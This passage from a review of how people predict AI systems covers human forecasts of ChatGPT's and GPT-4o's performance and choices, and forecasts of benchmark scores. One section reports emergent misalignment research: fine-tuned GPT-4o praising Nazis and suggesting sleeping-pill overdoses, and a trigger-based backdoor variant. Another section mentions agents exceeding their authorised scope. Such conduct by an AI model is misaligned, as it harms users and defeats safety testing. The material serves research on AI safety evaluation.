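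### What people conclude from one success or failure

The participants were also tested on how they revise their beliefs. Each predicted success on one of the ten hardest problems, then saw ChatGPT (or the other person) succeed or fail on a different problem, and then predicted again. The different problem was either very easy or very hard for people. Raux (2023) set out the expected pattern in the study's preregistration, *Human learning about AI performance*.

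The results fit this pattern, with predictions for ChatGPT rising more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. The typical hard problem was about 80 points harder, and by the paper's estimates this added about 13 points to the rise. After a failure, predictions fell about 5 points less if the problem was hard. For predictions about other people, the corresponding effects were about 16 and 11 points.

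People therefore treated ChatGPT's mistakes on easy problems as worse than its mistakes on hard ones, but the effect was modest. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also generalise directly between similar problems. When ChatGPT solves a hard problem, its success suggests high ability, and the problem is also similar to the hard one people have to predict, so both effects raise their predictions. With failures the effects conflict, because failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability, but a failed hard problem is more similar to the one they have to predict. Asking people to predict success on an easy problem would help to separate the effects. Raux's preregistration leaves this out because predictions for ChatGPT on easy problems already averaged over 90%, which leaves little room for them to rise.

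The result for failures is also less secure because more participants failed a comprehension check after seeing ChatGPT fail. The researchers replaced them, so those who remained may have been less typical.

The ability model applies within one subject, such as mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that it could also explain a finding by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, that people generalise from a language model's performance in mathematics to its performance in physics but not in literature. People may believe that ability in mathematics and ability in physics go together.

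### Choosing between a person and an AI

When people wrongly predict whether an AI will succeed, they can give it the wrong work. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 made trained consultants less productive when they misjudged whether it could do a task. The ability model suggests that such mistakes may persist even as people see more results.

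Suppose people solve 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while an AI solves 66% of both. An employer should give the AI only the hard problems. But an employer who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI has to explain its record by a single level of ability. Using the logistic curve common in educational testing, the employer would estimate from these figures that the AI solves about 90% of easy problems and 42% of hard ones. The employer would be right about the AI's average of 66% but wrong about both kinds of problem. Because both estimates are higher than the human rates, the employer would give the AI all the problems, and further results would not change this decision.

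Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version of this. A choice is stable if it is best given the employer's belief about the AI, and that belief is the best available fit to the results the choice produces. Under full projection, using the AI for only one kind of task is never stable. Using it for nothing is always stable, because an employer who never tries the AI gets no evidence against a low opinion of it. If the AI improves over time, employers who project therefore adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

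An experiment in August 2024 tested this using the success rates in the example. Blue problems were easy for people and green ones were hard. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a problem, gave it to either a person or the AI, and learned whether their choice had solved it. They then made one final decision about who should do ten more problems of each colour. For one group, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo, and appeared to type its answers. For the other group, the instructions presented it as a black box and left out every human reference.

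In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group (p = 0.016). The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group did, compared with 73% of the black-box group (p = 0.046).

These percentages come from a second sample of only 117 people. In the first sample, of 309 people, the black-box group was also less likely to give the AI everything, but it was no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many of these participants had misjudged which colour of problem was harder for people, so they told the second sample that blue problems were grade-school level and green ones high-school level. That correction is reasonable, but the improvement in choices still needs to be replicated.

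The black-box presentation also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, which by itself could have made them use it less. But the difference between the groups was about 20 percentage points even after the researchers adjusted for initial expectations. By the end, the black-box group's beliefs about the AI's success on easy and hard problems were uncorrelated, as one would expect if people had stopped attributing both to a single ability. The two presentations differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show whether the name, the logo or something else mattered.

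Even in the Morgan group, more than half the participants ended up making a choice that, according to the theory, someone who projects fully would not make. Most people evidently projected only in part, or learned to stop. They might have done better still if mistakes had reduced the number of correct answers by more. Over the final 20 problems, the best choice would produce an average of 14.4 correct answers, and giving everything to the AI would produce 13.2. Using only people would have been a much worse mistake, producing 10.1.

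### Strange mistakes and willingness to use an AI

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot already in public use on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a user's question to a stock of questions whose answers people have checked. Its answers are sound, but it sometimes answers the wrong question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

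The researchers selected five pairs of exchanges from real conversations. In each pair, users had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers, but one answer was a more understandable mistake than the other. The researchers then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw understandable mistakes and the rest saw strange ones.

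After each answer, participants estimated the chance that the chatbot, Dewey, would answer a random parenting question correctly. After the useless answers, these estimates fell 80% more among people who saw strange mistakes than among people who saw understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the second. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used the chatbot. These are only about 6 and 15 people, so the evidence on actual use is weak.

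Both groups judged the same chatbot, so the selection of examples alone changed their predictions. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that strange mistakes are weak evidence about Dewey's quality because it matches texts differently than a person does. That is plausible for Dewey, whose answers users mostly found very useful. But the experiment did not compare chatbots, so it does not show whether those that make stranger mistakes tend to be less accurate overall.

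In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found less evidence that the kind of mistake matters. They were interested in the "jagged frontier", the tendency of AI systems to fail at some things people find easy while succeeding at things people find hard. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

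More errors led to lower bids. People bid 27 cents on average after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids were also slightly lower after errors on simple diagrams (23 cents on average) than after errors on complex ones (25 cents), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). In survey answers, people expected AI to be less useful after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones (p = 0.036).

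The result contradicts human projection less directly than it might seem to, because the average bids combine simple and complex diagrams. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for the complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. The pattern was also easy to see, because the diagrams were shown in order of increasing or decreasing complexity. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of errors as long as they can see it clearly. People rely on calculators, for example, even though a calculator's abilities are very different from a person's.

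The bids also responded surprisingly little to the tool's record. A participant who was indifferent to risk and expected to do as well as the demonstration would have bid up to 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five, a difference of 20 cents. The actual difference was 6 cents. The bids are only a rough guide to what participants predicted, because people differ in how they feel about risk. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have bid less because they doubted their own skill.

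### Learning an AI's strengths and weaknesses

In the ChatGPT experiment, ChatGPT was better at the problems than people were, which made it harder to compare people with AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) avoided this difficulty by using language models whose accuracy on each trivia topic was close to that of the people in the comparison. This required models that were weak even at the time. In January 2023, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system.

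Participants who never learned any scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, but expected other people to get only 0.8 more. Those who learned the real scores after each set adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets, and slowly after that. Even after all the feedback, they rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people, and the less accurate systems about 0.2 points higher.

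Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, the family of testing models that inspired the ability model, to infer what people believed. In these models, a score depends on the solver's ability minus the difficulty of the questions, and researchers usually estimate both from many actual scores. Kelly and colleagues instead used participants' estimates of the other agent's scores to infer how able each participant thought the agent was and how difficult they thought it would find each set of questions.

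They then compared two versions, one in which people attribute a single general ability to an agent and one in which they attribute a separate ability for each topic. For AI systems, the second predicted participants' later estimates better, with an average log loss of 1.72 against 1.82, so people do notice that an AI can be better at one topic than another. Spreading the probability evenly over all scores from 0 to 12 would have given 2.56. These losses measure how well the researchers predicted the participants, not how well the participants predicted the AI.

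Participants expected an AI's abilities in different topics to be much more strongly correlated than another person's, although the real correlations were similar. After the first round of feedback on a less accurate AI, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, even though their estimates for mathematics and video games were already too low. By the end, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average, so they underrated it where it was strongest and overrated it where it was weakest.

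One finding seems to conflict with human projection, the idea that people assume an AI struggles where they do. When people judged another person, the best-fitting version assumed that they used their own sense of how hard the questions were and adjusted for the other person's ability. When they judged an AI, a version with no link to their own performance fitted slightly better, with a log loss of 2.13 against 2.18.

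The two results conflict less than they seem to. Dreyfuss and Raux also found that difficulty mattered less in predictions about an AI than in predictions about a person, though it still mattered a good deal. They measured how hard a problem is for people in general, whereas Kelly and colleagues compared predictions about the AI with each participant's view of their own performance. A participant who knows nothing about art may still recognise which art questions most people would find hard. The difference in fit is also small, and neither study tested whether projection depends on the subject matter. People may have firmer ideas about what makes a sum hard than about what makes a trivia question hard for a machine.

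Feedback improved people's predictions in both studies, but how much they learned probably depended on how clearly they could see the pattern. In the delegation experiment, a coloured border marked each problem's kind, and participants could see up to 30 of the AI's results for each kind. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' participants, who also improved with feedback, practised on a single question. Kelly and colleagues' participants received only four scores for each topic, and their estimates were still changing at the end. People who use a chatbot for everyday work usually have less to go on, because their tasks vary and aren't sorted into kinds, and often nobody tells them whether the answer was right.

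## Predicting what a model will choose and how it will behave

Some decisions that people hand to a chatbot have no right answer. For example, how much of a windfall to give away or put into a risky investment depends on what its owner wants. It makes no sense to predict whether the chatbot will decide correctly in such a case, but the owner still needs to know roughly what it would choose before she can sensibly let it choose for her.

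### Economic choices made by GPT-4o

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 study of such predictions with 300 people in the United States. Participants first made nine choices for small amounts of real money, counted in tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They then predicted what "an AI chatbot", instructed to act for a busy human user, chose in the same nine problems and one new one. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and knew that it had faced each problem thousands of times and that they had to predict its average choice. A prediction within 10% of that average earned 10 cents. The study did not tell participants that the chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

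Two problems were bets. In the small one, a person could wager up to 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling the wager and a 65% chance of losing it. The large one allowed a wager of up to 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of getting back two and a half times as much. In a third problem, the person named the smallest payment in 60 days that they would accept in place of 150 tokens in 30 days. In several others, the person decided how many tokens to give to a stranger. The last two were games. One was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the other, each player named a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number was closest to two-thirds of the average won.

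The table shows averages for seven of the nine problems. The text below explains the last two columns.

| Problem | People's own choice | People's prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice | Relative accuracy | Self-projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bet (of 100) | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Large bet (of 200) | 92 | 97 | 123 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Payment for waiting | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
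| Gift from 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gift from 100, doubled for the recipient | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Cooperation in the dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Number-guessing game | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Relative accuracy measures where the average prediction P falls between the average human choice X and GPT-4o's average choice Y. The formula, 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|), gives 1 if the prediction matches GPT-4o, 0 if it matches people, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both. For the gift from 100 tokens, the unrounded figures are P = 31.68, X = 27.27 and Y = 48.94. The prediction is 17.26 tokens from GPT-4o's choice and 4.41 from the human average, so relative accuracy is 1 − 17.26/21.67, or 0.20. Participants correctly expected GPT-4o to be more generous than people, but their average prediction covered only a fifth of the difference.

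Across all nine problems the measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, and every 95% confidence interval lay below 0.5. The score for the small bet overstates participants' accuracy because the formula ignores direction. Participants expected GPT-4o to wager more than people do, but it wagered far less. They would have been closer if they had predicted the human average.

The two bets suggest that GPT-4o responds to better odds more strongly than people do, whereas participants expected it to respond about as weakly. Each token wagered returns 1.05 tokens on average in the small bet and 1.25 in the large one. People wagered 32% of their tokens on the small bet and 46% on the large one, while GPT-4o wagered 12% and 62%.

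Individual predictions were poor even by a very low standard. With every problem rescaled to run from 0 to 100, a typical participant missed GPT-4o's choice by roughly 30 points. Someone who always named the middle of the scale would have missed by about 20. (The bonus rewarded near-hits and not a small average error, so participants had some reason to make bolder guesses.)

### Projecting one's own preferences

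People tended to place GPT-4o too close to the average person, which He and colleagues call anthropomorphic projection. It resembles Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people project human difficulty onto AI when they predict its success. People's predictions were also related to their own choices, which He and colleagues call self-projection. Those who gave away more predicted that GPT-4o would give away more, and those who took bigger risks predicted that it would take bigger risks.

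The last column of the table measures this with the slope of a line fitted through participants' choices and predictions. For the gift from 100 tokens, the slope was 0.35, so people who gave 50 tokens predicted a gift about 17 tokens larger, on average, than people who gave nothing, although both were predicting the same chatbot. Slopes were positive and statistically significant in all nine problems. They probably understate the effect, because people choose somewhat carelessly and that noise flattens the slope. Correcting for it raised the 0.35 to 0.41.

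To check whether participants were just repeating their earlier answers, He and colleagues used the tenth problem, a gift from 200 tokens, for which participants had made no choice themselves. Those who had been generous in the other gift problems still predicted a larger gift from GPT-4o, while participants' choices in the bets were much less informative about their predictions. This is good evidence that people project something like a general level of generosity. It doesn't entirely rule out repetition, since a person who had given half of 100 tokens and half of 300 could easily predict half of 200.

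People project onto each other too. In September 2025, 300 new participants made the same choices and then predicted the average choices of other participants. The slopes relating their predictions to their own choices were similar to those found when people predicted GPT-4o's choices, and on average slightly steeper. But their average predictions were far more accurate. They predicted an average gift of 24 out of 100 tokens, when it was 20, and a cooperation rate of 56%, when it was 55%. The average predictions for GPT-4o were off by 17 tokens and 41 percentage points.

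When people predict other people's choices by projecting their own, the group's average prediction suffers little, because the members' own choices scatter around the right answer and their errors largely cancel. When they predict GPT-4o, their choices scatter around the wrong answer, so averaging doesn't correct the error. Averaging doesn't help an individual user in either case. He and colleagues put little weight on the exact comparison because the two groups also differed in age and were recruited eight months apart, but recruitment is unlikely to explain differences this large.

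Experience with AI did not make people's predictions more accurate. People who used it at least two days a week had almost the same average error as everyone else, and those who paid for a subscription were, if anything, slightly worse. Using a chatbot to draft emails probably teaches a person little about how it would gamble. The 33 participants who copied text from the page during the study had errors about 15% smaller, perhaps because some of them pasted the problems into a chatbot to see its answers.

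### Which model, and in which setting?

Asking one chatbot helps people predict another only if the two behave alike. He and colleagues gave the same problems to three other models. Out of 100 tokens, GPT-4o-mini gave away 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. The participants' average prediction of 32 was far off for GPT-4o but only one token off for GPT-4o-mini. Across the three models, the average prediction was closer to the model's choice than to people's in 5 of 27 cases. The main finding mostly holds for these models, even though their choices differ. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also found that four models behaved differently in the same games. In a game where players contribute to a common pot, DeepSeek contributed more than people did and Qwen contributed less.

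A model's choices in one setting can also be a poor guide to its choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated several models' preferences from their answers in separate tests, then used the estimates to predict the outcome of the final round of economic games. In every game, every model earned more for itself than the estimates implied. A statistical model made these predictions, but a person who asked a chatbot about fairness before trusting it to negotiate could make the same mistake.

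GPT-4o also had to answer without writing out its reasoning, and a model that reasons first might choose differently. He and colleagues accept that newer models may come closer to what people expect. They think self-projection will last longer, because people with different preferences will keep making different predictions about the same answer, and those predictions can't all be right.

They also work out how such errors would affect delegation. Suppose studying a decision properly takes a person too much effort, and when she guesses, she typically misses her ideal choice by 1 unit. An AI would miss it by 5.1 units, but she perceives only a fifth of that, or 1.02, so she prefers to guess. The developer then improves the AI until it misses by 4.9 units. She perceives 0.98 and hands over the decision, so the improvement leaves her worse off, with an error of 4.9 instead of 1. This result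 is only theoretical, because the experiment never let anyone delegate.

Giving money to a stranger is the closest these problems come to a moral choice. Mayne and colleagues' study included moral dilemmas, but language models made the predictions. Neither study shows how well people predict a chatbot's answers to moral or political questions. The generosity results are a reason not to assume they would do it well, because people's views on such questions differ widely and each person may expect the chatbot to share theirs.

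### Asking researchers before they know the result

He and colleagues told participants exactly which quantity to predict. With unwanted behaviour, thinking of the right question is often the harder part. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as intended, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis. When a user mentioned being bored, it sometimes suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills.

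Evans said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the group came across this with a model they had trained for a different project, on whether models can describe their own learned habits. The model's answers gave it a low score for alignment with human values, and Betley then tried some unrelated questions out of curiosity, not because a theory had suggested it.

Before publishing, the group surveyed researchers who had not heard the result. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary that collects early reactions to the paper, quotes Evans's account of the survey. The researchers read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in among other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans's account doesn't give the number of respondents or the distribution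 of their ratings.

Mixing real results with invented ones was a good idea, because a researcher asked about a single strange outcome can guess that it happened. The survey also recorded opinion before the announcement, which soon proved useful. *On Emergent Misalignment* describes several people responding online that they had expected the result all along. One told Evans that training a model to undermine its users in one area would obviously make it worse in others. Evans could answer that researchers asked in advance had not expected it.

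Surprise ratings can't be scored with a Brier score or log loss because they aren't probabilities. They also depend on how specific each item was. A model mentioning Hitler is a much narrower outcome than a model behaving badly outside its training task, so a sensible person should find it more surprising, even if she half expects the broader outcome. Colin Fraser, a commentator quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, correctly predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but the actual result still surprised him. Showing that the respondents predicted badly would require knowing how they rated the invented results and, ideally, how those experiments would have turned out.

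The details were hard to foresee even for someone who knew the main result. If the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the broader misbehaviour did not appear. Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP interview, reasonably suggested that longer training might either make the model more malicious in general or teach it to be malicious only about code, so that its other answers would return to normal. In the one experiment the group had run, repeating the training data changed the amount of misbehaviour very little.

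A later paper, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), reproduced the phenomenon but found it sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but the researchers found that this effect depended largely on the length of the responses. A forecast about an experiment like this has to specify the set-up closely, or two forecasters may disagree only because they imagine different data.

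Numerical forecasts are easier to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) predicted the results of a randomised trial that tested whether mid-2025 language models help novices with laboratory biology. The trial measured the share of novices who completed three core tasks.

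| | Median forecast | Median virologist's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 40% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts imply a gain of about 15 percentage points from the language models, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. Part of the error was unrelated to AI, since forecasters also overrated novices who had only the internet. Virologists overrated both groups most, perhaps because people who do such work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. These forecasters expected more danger than the trial found, whereas the researchers in Evans's survey had expected less. Two studies are too few to show whether forecasters generally expect too much danger or too little.

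### Why published surprises are a selected sample

A list of famous surprises would make AI systems look very hard to predict, because it leaves out the experiments that turned out as expected, which researchers are less likely to write up and readers are less likely to remember. Suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments and correctly predict 950 of the results. If 40 of the 50 surprises become well known, but only 95 of the expected results do, then surprises make up about 30% of the well-known results but only 5% of all results.

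Researchers also select which results to feature within a single paper. Evans said on AXRP that his group had picked some of the more colourful answers for its figures and put many more online. The modified GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on the paper's featured questions, which the researchers had selected because the behaviour showed up there, and 6% of the time on a set of questions fixed in advance. A reader who saw only the featured examples might think the model was malicious nearly all the time, although most of its answers were as friendly as before.

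The follow-up studies are selected in a similar way. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London produced the same effect, at higher rates, with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Anyone who knew of the first result had reason to expect some of this, so these are not several independent surprises. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes studies in this area for mostly presenting their findings as chance discoveries instead of testing principles that would predict where the effect should occur.

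Some surprises, however, never reach the list because nobody notices them. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations* reports signs of misalignment inside models when as little as 5% of their training data was bad. The best tests of the models' answers detected it only when the share was 50% or more. If Betley and colleagues had used a smaller share of bad data, they might have seen nothing odd. The published record can therefore exaggerate how often predictions fail and still omit important failures. To estimate the real rate, researchers would have to collect forecasts for a series of experiments before running any of them, and then report every result.

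### Incidents and rare behaviour

Developers reported in 2026 that some of their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Such reports matter for safety, but they do not show how predictable the behaviour was unless someone recorded a forecast beforehand. Perhaps nobody imagined the incident, or perhaps the developer thought it quite likely and judged the precautions good enough.

A forecast that gave the incident a low probability may still have been right. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance that an agent will exceed its authority on any one job. Over 100 independent jobs, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so the developer should expect one. Someone who heard only about the job that went wrong might think the developer had failed to foresee it. To judge the forecast, one also needs to know how the other 99 jobs went.

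The opposite mistake is to infer that a behaviour will not occur because a test did not find it. If the behaviour has probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this "rule of three", one can be 95% confident after n trials with no events that the rate is below about 3/n. Evans recalled that the original GPT-4o gave essentially no misaligned answers in thousands of samples. If there were none in 3,000, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that handled ten million similar conversations a day might produce 10,000 misaligned answers.

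The rule also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use. Betley and colleagues trained one version of their model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers to other questions when the trigger was present, and behaved normally otherwise. A tester who didn't know the trigger could collect a million good answers, and the 3/n bound still wouldn't apply to prompts containing it. Evans warned of a less contrived case, in which a model misbehaves only while writing code and the safety tests consist of ordinary conversation.

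Most of the experiments described so far could not have detected skill at predicting rare behaviour, because they score average cases. In He and colleagues' experiment, for example, the target was GPT-4o's average choice, calculated from the 20 most probable answers to each problem, which together made up 99.6% of the total probability. The omitted answers hardly affect the average, but they account for 1 answer in 250 and could include a very odd choice.

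Predictions about rare behaviour take far more trials to test. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files on 1 job in 1,000. One forecaster predicts exactly that rate, and another predicts that it will never happen. In a test of 100 jobs, there is a 90% chance that no files are deleted and the second forecaster scores better. About 3,000 jobs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. A tester can save time by looking for inputs that provoke the behaviour, but the rate she measures then applies to those inputs and doesn't test a forecast about ordinary use.

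## Forecasting quizzes and forecasts of benchmark scores

Testing a forecast about rare behaviour can take thousands of trials. It is much easier to check a prediction of whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, or what it will score on a benchmark. Since 2023 a public quiz has let anyone predict which questions GPT-4 gets right, and since 2021 several contests and panels have asked forecasters to predict benchmark scores months or years ahead. The average score on the quiz is poor, and many of the benchmark forecasts were too low, but the reasons differ.

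### Carlini's quiz about GPT-4

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) asks players to give the probability that GPT-4, as OpenAI first released it, will answer each of 28 questions correctly. The questions include the capital of France, a set of crossword clues, a chess position and a restaurant bill. Carlini, who works on machine learning and security, had the impression that most people who speak confidently about the abilities and limits of language models don't know what current models can do. The quiz lets them test their knowledge and scores them by average log loss, where lower is better.

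A player who leaves every answer at the default of 50% has a loss of 0.69. The average player does much worse. A Carlini results page saved in July 2026 lists other players' average loss on each of 28 questions, and the mean of these figures is 1.40. Only two are below 0.69, those for the capital of France (0.12) and integration by parts (0.56). The highest is 2.39, for a question labelled "ASCII hello". The figures seem stable, since those on another Carlini page, from March 2026, also have a mean of 1.40.

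Someone who knows a good deal about GPT-4 could still get a score like this through overconfidence. A player who is right about 70% of the questions but always claims to be 99% sure loses 0.01 on each correct prediction and 4.61 on each mistake, so the average loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 4.61, or 1.39. Claiming to be 70% sure of the same predictions would reduce the average loss to 0.61, which is better than the default.

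The two saved pages also give the scores of the individual players they belong to, and the contrast between them is instructive.

| | July 2026 page | March 2026 page |
|---|---|---|
| Gave more than 50% to what happened | 15 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Largest loss on one question | 6.91 | 2.31 |
| Average loss | 1.23 | 0.85 |

The player on the July page answered about 0.1% or 99.9% on 13 questions and was wrong on three of them. Those three mistakes account for 60% of the player's total loss, and the average loss on the other 25 questions is 0.55. If the player had claimed 77% confidence on each of the 13 questions, matching the share answered correctly (10 of 13), the average loss on them would have been 0.54 instead of 1.59. The player on the March page got one fewer question right but ended with a much better score because they never gave the actual outcome less than about a 10% chance.

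A few extreme answers can distort the averages for all players in the same way. Almost everyone must have expected GPT-4 to know the capital of France. But if one player in 60 gave it a 0.1% chance, perhaps after misreading the scale, and everyone else gave it 99.9%, the average loss would be 0.12, which is the figure on the results page. The typical player may therefore have done better than the average of 1.40.

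The choice of questions matters at least as much. Carlini picked them by hand, and he invites players on the results page to submit questions "that reveal surprising capabilities or weaknesses in GPT-4". If he chose the original 28 with the same aim, many of them have answers that a sensible player wouldn't expect. That would worsen the scores of informed players but not the score of the default answer, which is 0.69 on any set of questions.

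A quiz of surprising questions can even make a well-calibrated person look overconfident. Suppose that, on the questions people ordinarily ask, a player is right 80% of the time and claims to be 80% sure. Her average loss is 0.50. On the quiz she might be right only half the time, and if she still claimed to be 80% sure, her loss would rise to 0.92. She would read on the results page that she should be less confident. That is good advice for the quiz, but following it in her everyday use of GPT-4 would make her underconfident. A test of everyday prediction would need a random sample of the questions people ask.

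The players are not a random sample either. Most presumably found the quiz online, although a course at SIUE, a university in Illinois, assigned it as a class exercise. They had no money at stake. Anyone who played in 2026 was also judging a three-year-old model, and could easily have credited it with the abilities of newer ones. Dreyfuss and Raux's study of ChatGPT, which used a standard test and paid participants, is better evidence of how well people predict a language model. The quiz is more useful for teaching players how heavily confident mistakes are penalized.

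### The contests of 2021 and 2022

Forecasters who predict a benchmark score usually predict the best score that any model will have reached by a certain date. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, started a contest of this sort on four benchmarks. His group had created one of them, MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from school to postgraduate level. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000.

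*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the record scores as of 30 June 2022. Forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH, but the record was 50.3%. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1%, but the record was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasts were too low and too confident. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly optimistic, because the record in 2021 was 6.9%.

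On a test of whether image classifiers can resist adversarial changes, however, models improved somewhat more slowly than the forecasters expected.

The platform explains some of the overconfidence, since it limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result within his 90% range, but that the MATH result would very likely have surprised him anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, whose software set no such limits. The group gave only about a 25% chance that MATH scores would be above 50.3% by 2026.

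A reader of Steinhardt's post argued that forecasters should have allowed for large jumps, because hardly anyone had tried MATH yet. On LAMBADA, another benchmark, the record had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. The reader acknowledged having hindsight, but the argument is sensible, because a very low score on a new benchmark can mean that current methods can't solve the problems, or only that nobody has worked on them.

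Luck also contributed to the size of the MATH error. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and the result was published on the forecasts' target date. If it had been published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) found that they did well. The MATH record of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was at one point 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

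Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed most of the improvements that raised the MATH score, but he forgot that future models would train on more data, which made his forecast too low. He also overlooked that the next record-holder might have less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva had, which made his forecast too high. Because these errors worked in opposite directions, the good result partly hid the gaps in his reasoning.

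The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
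| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results are not independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. A forecaster who misjudged the pace of those advances would have been wrong on all four. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

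Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had been settled, most of which were not about AI. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple baselines, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't beat the trend baseline. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate on MATH, but the Institute notes that the baselines did well overall partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened.

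### Close forecasts and high ones for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked 421 people to forecast what would happen in AI in 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). During that time OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that immediately raised some of the record benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

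| Benchmark | Earlier record | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
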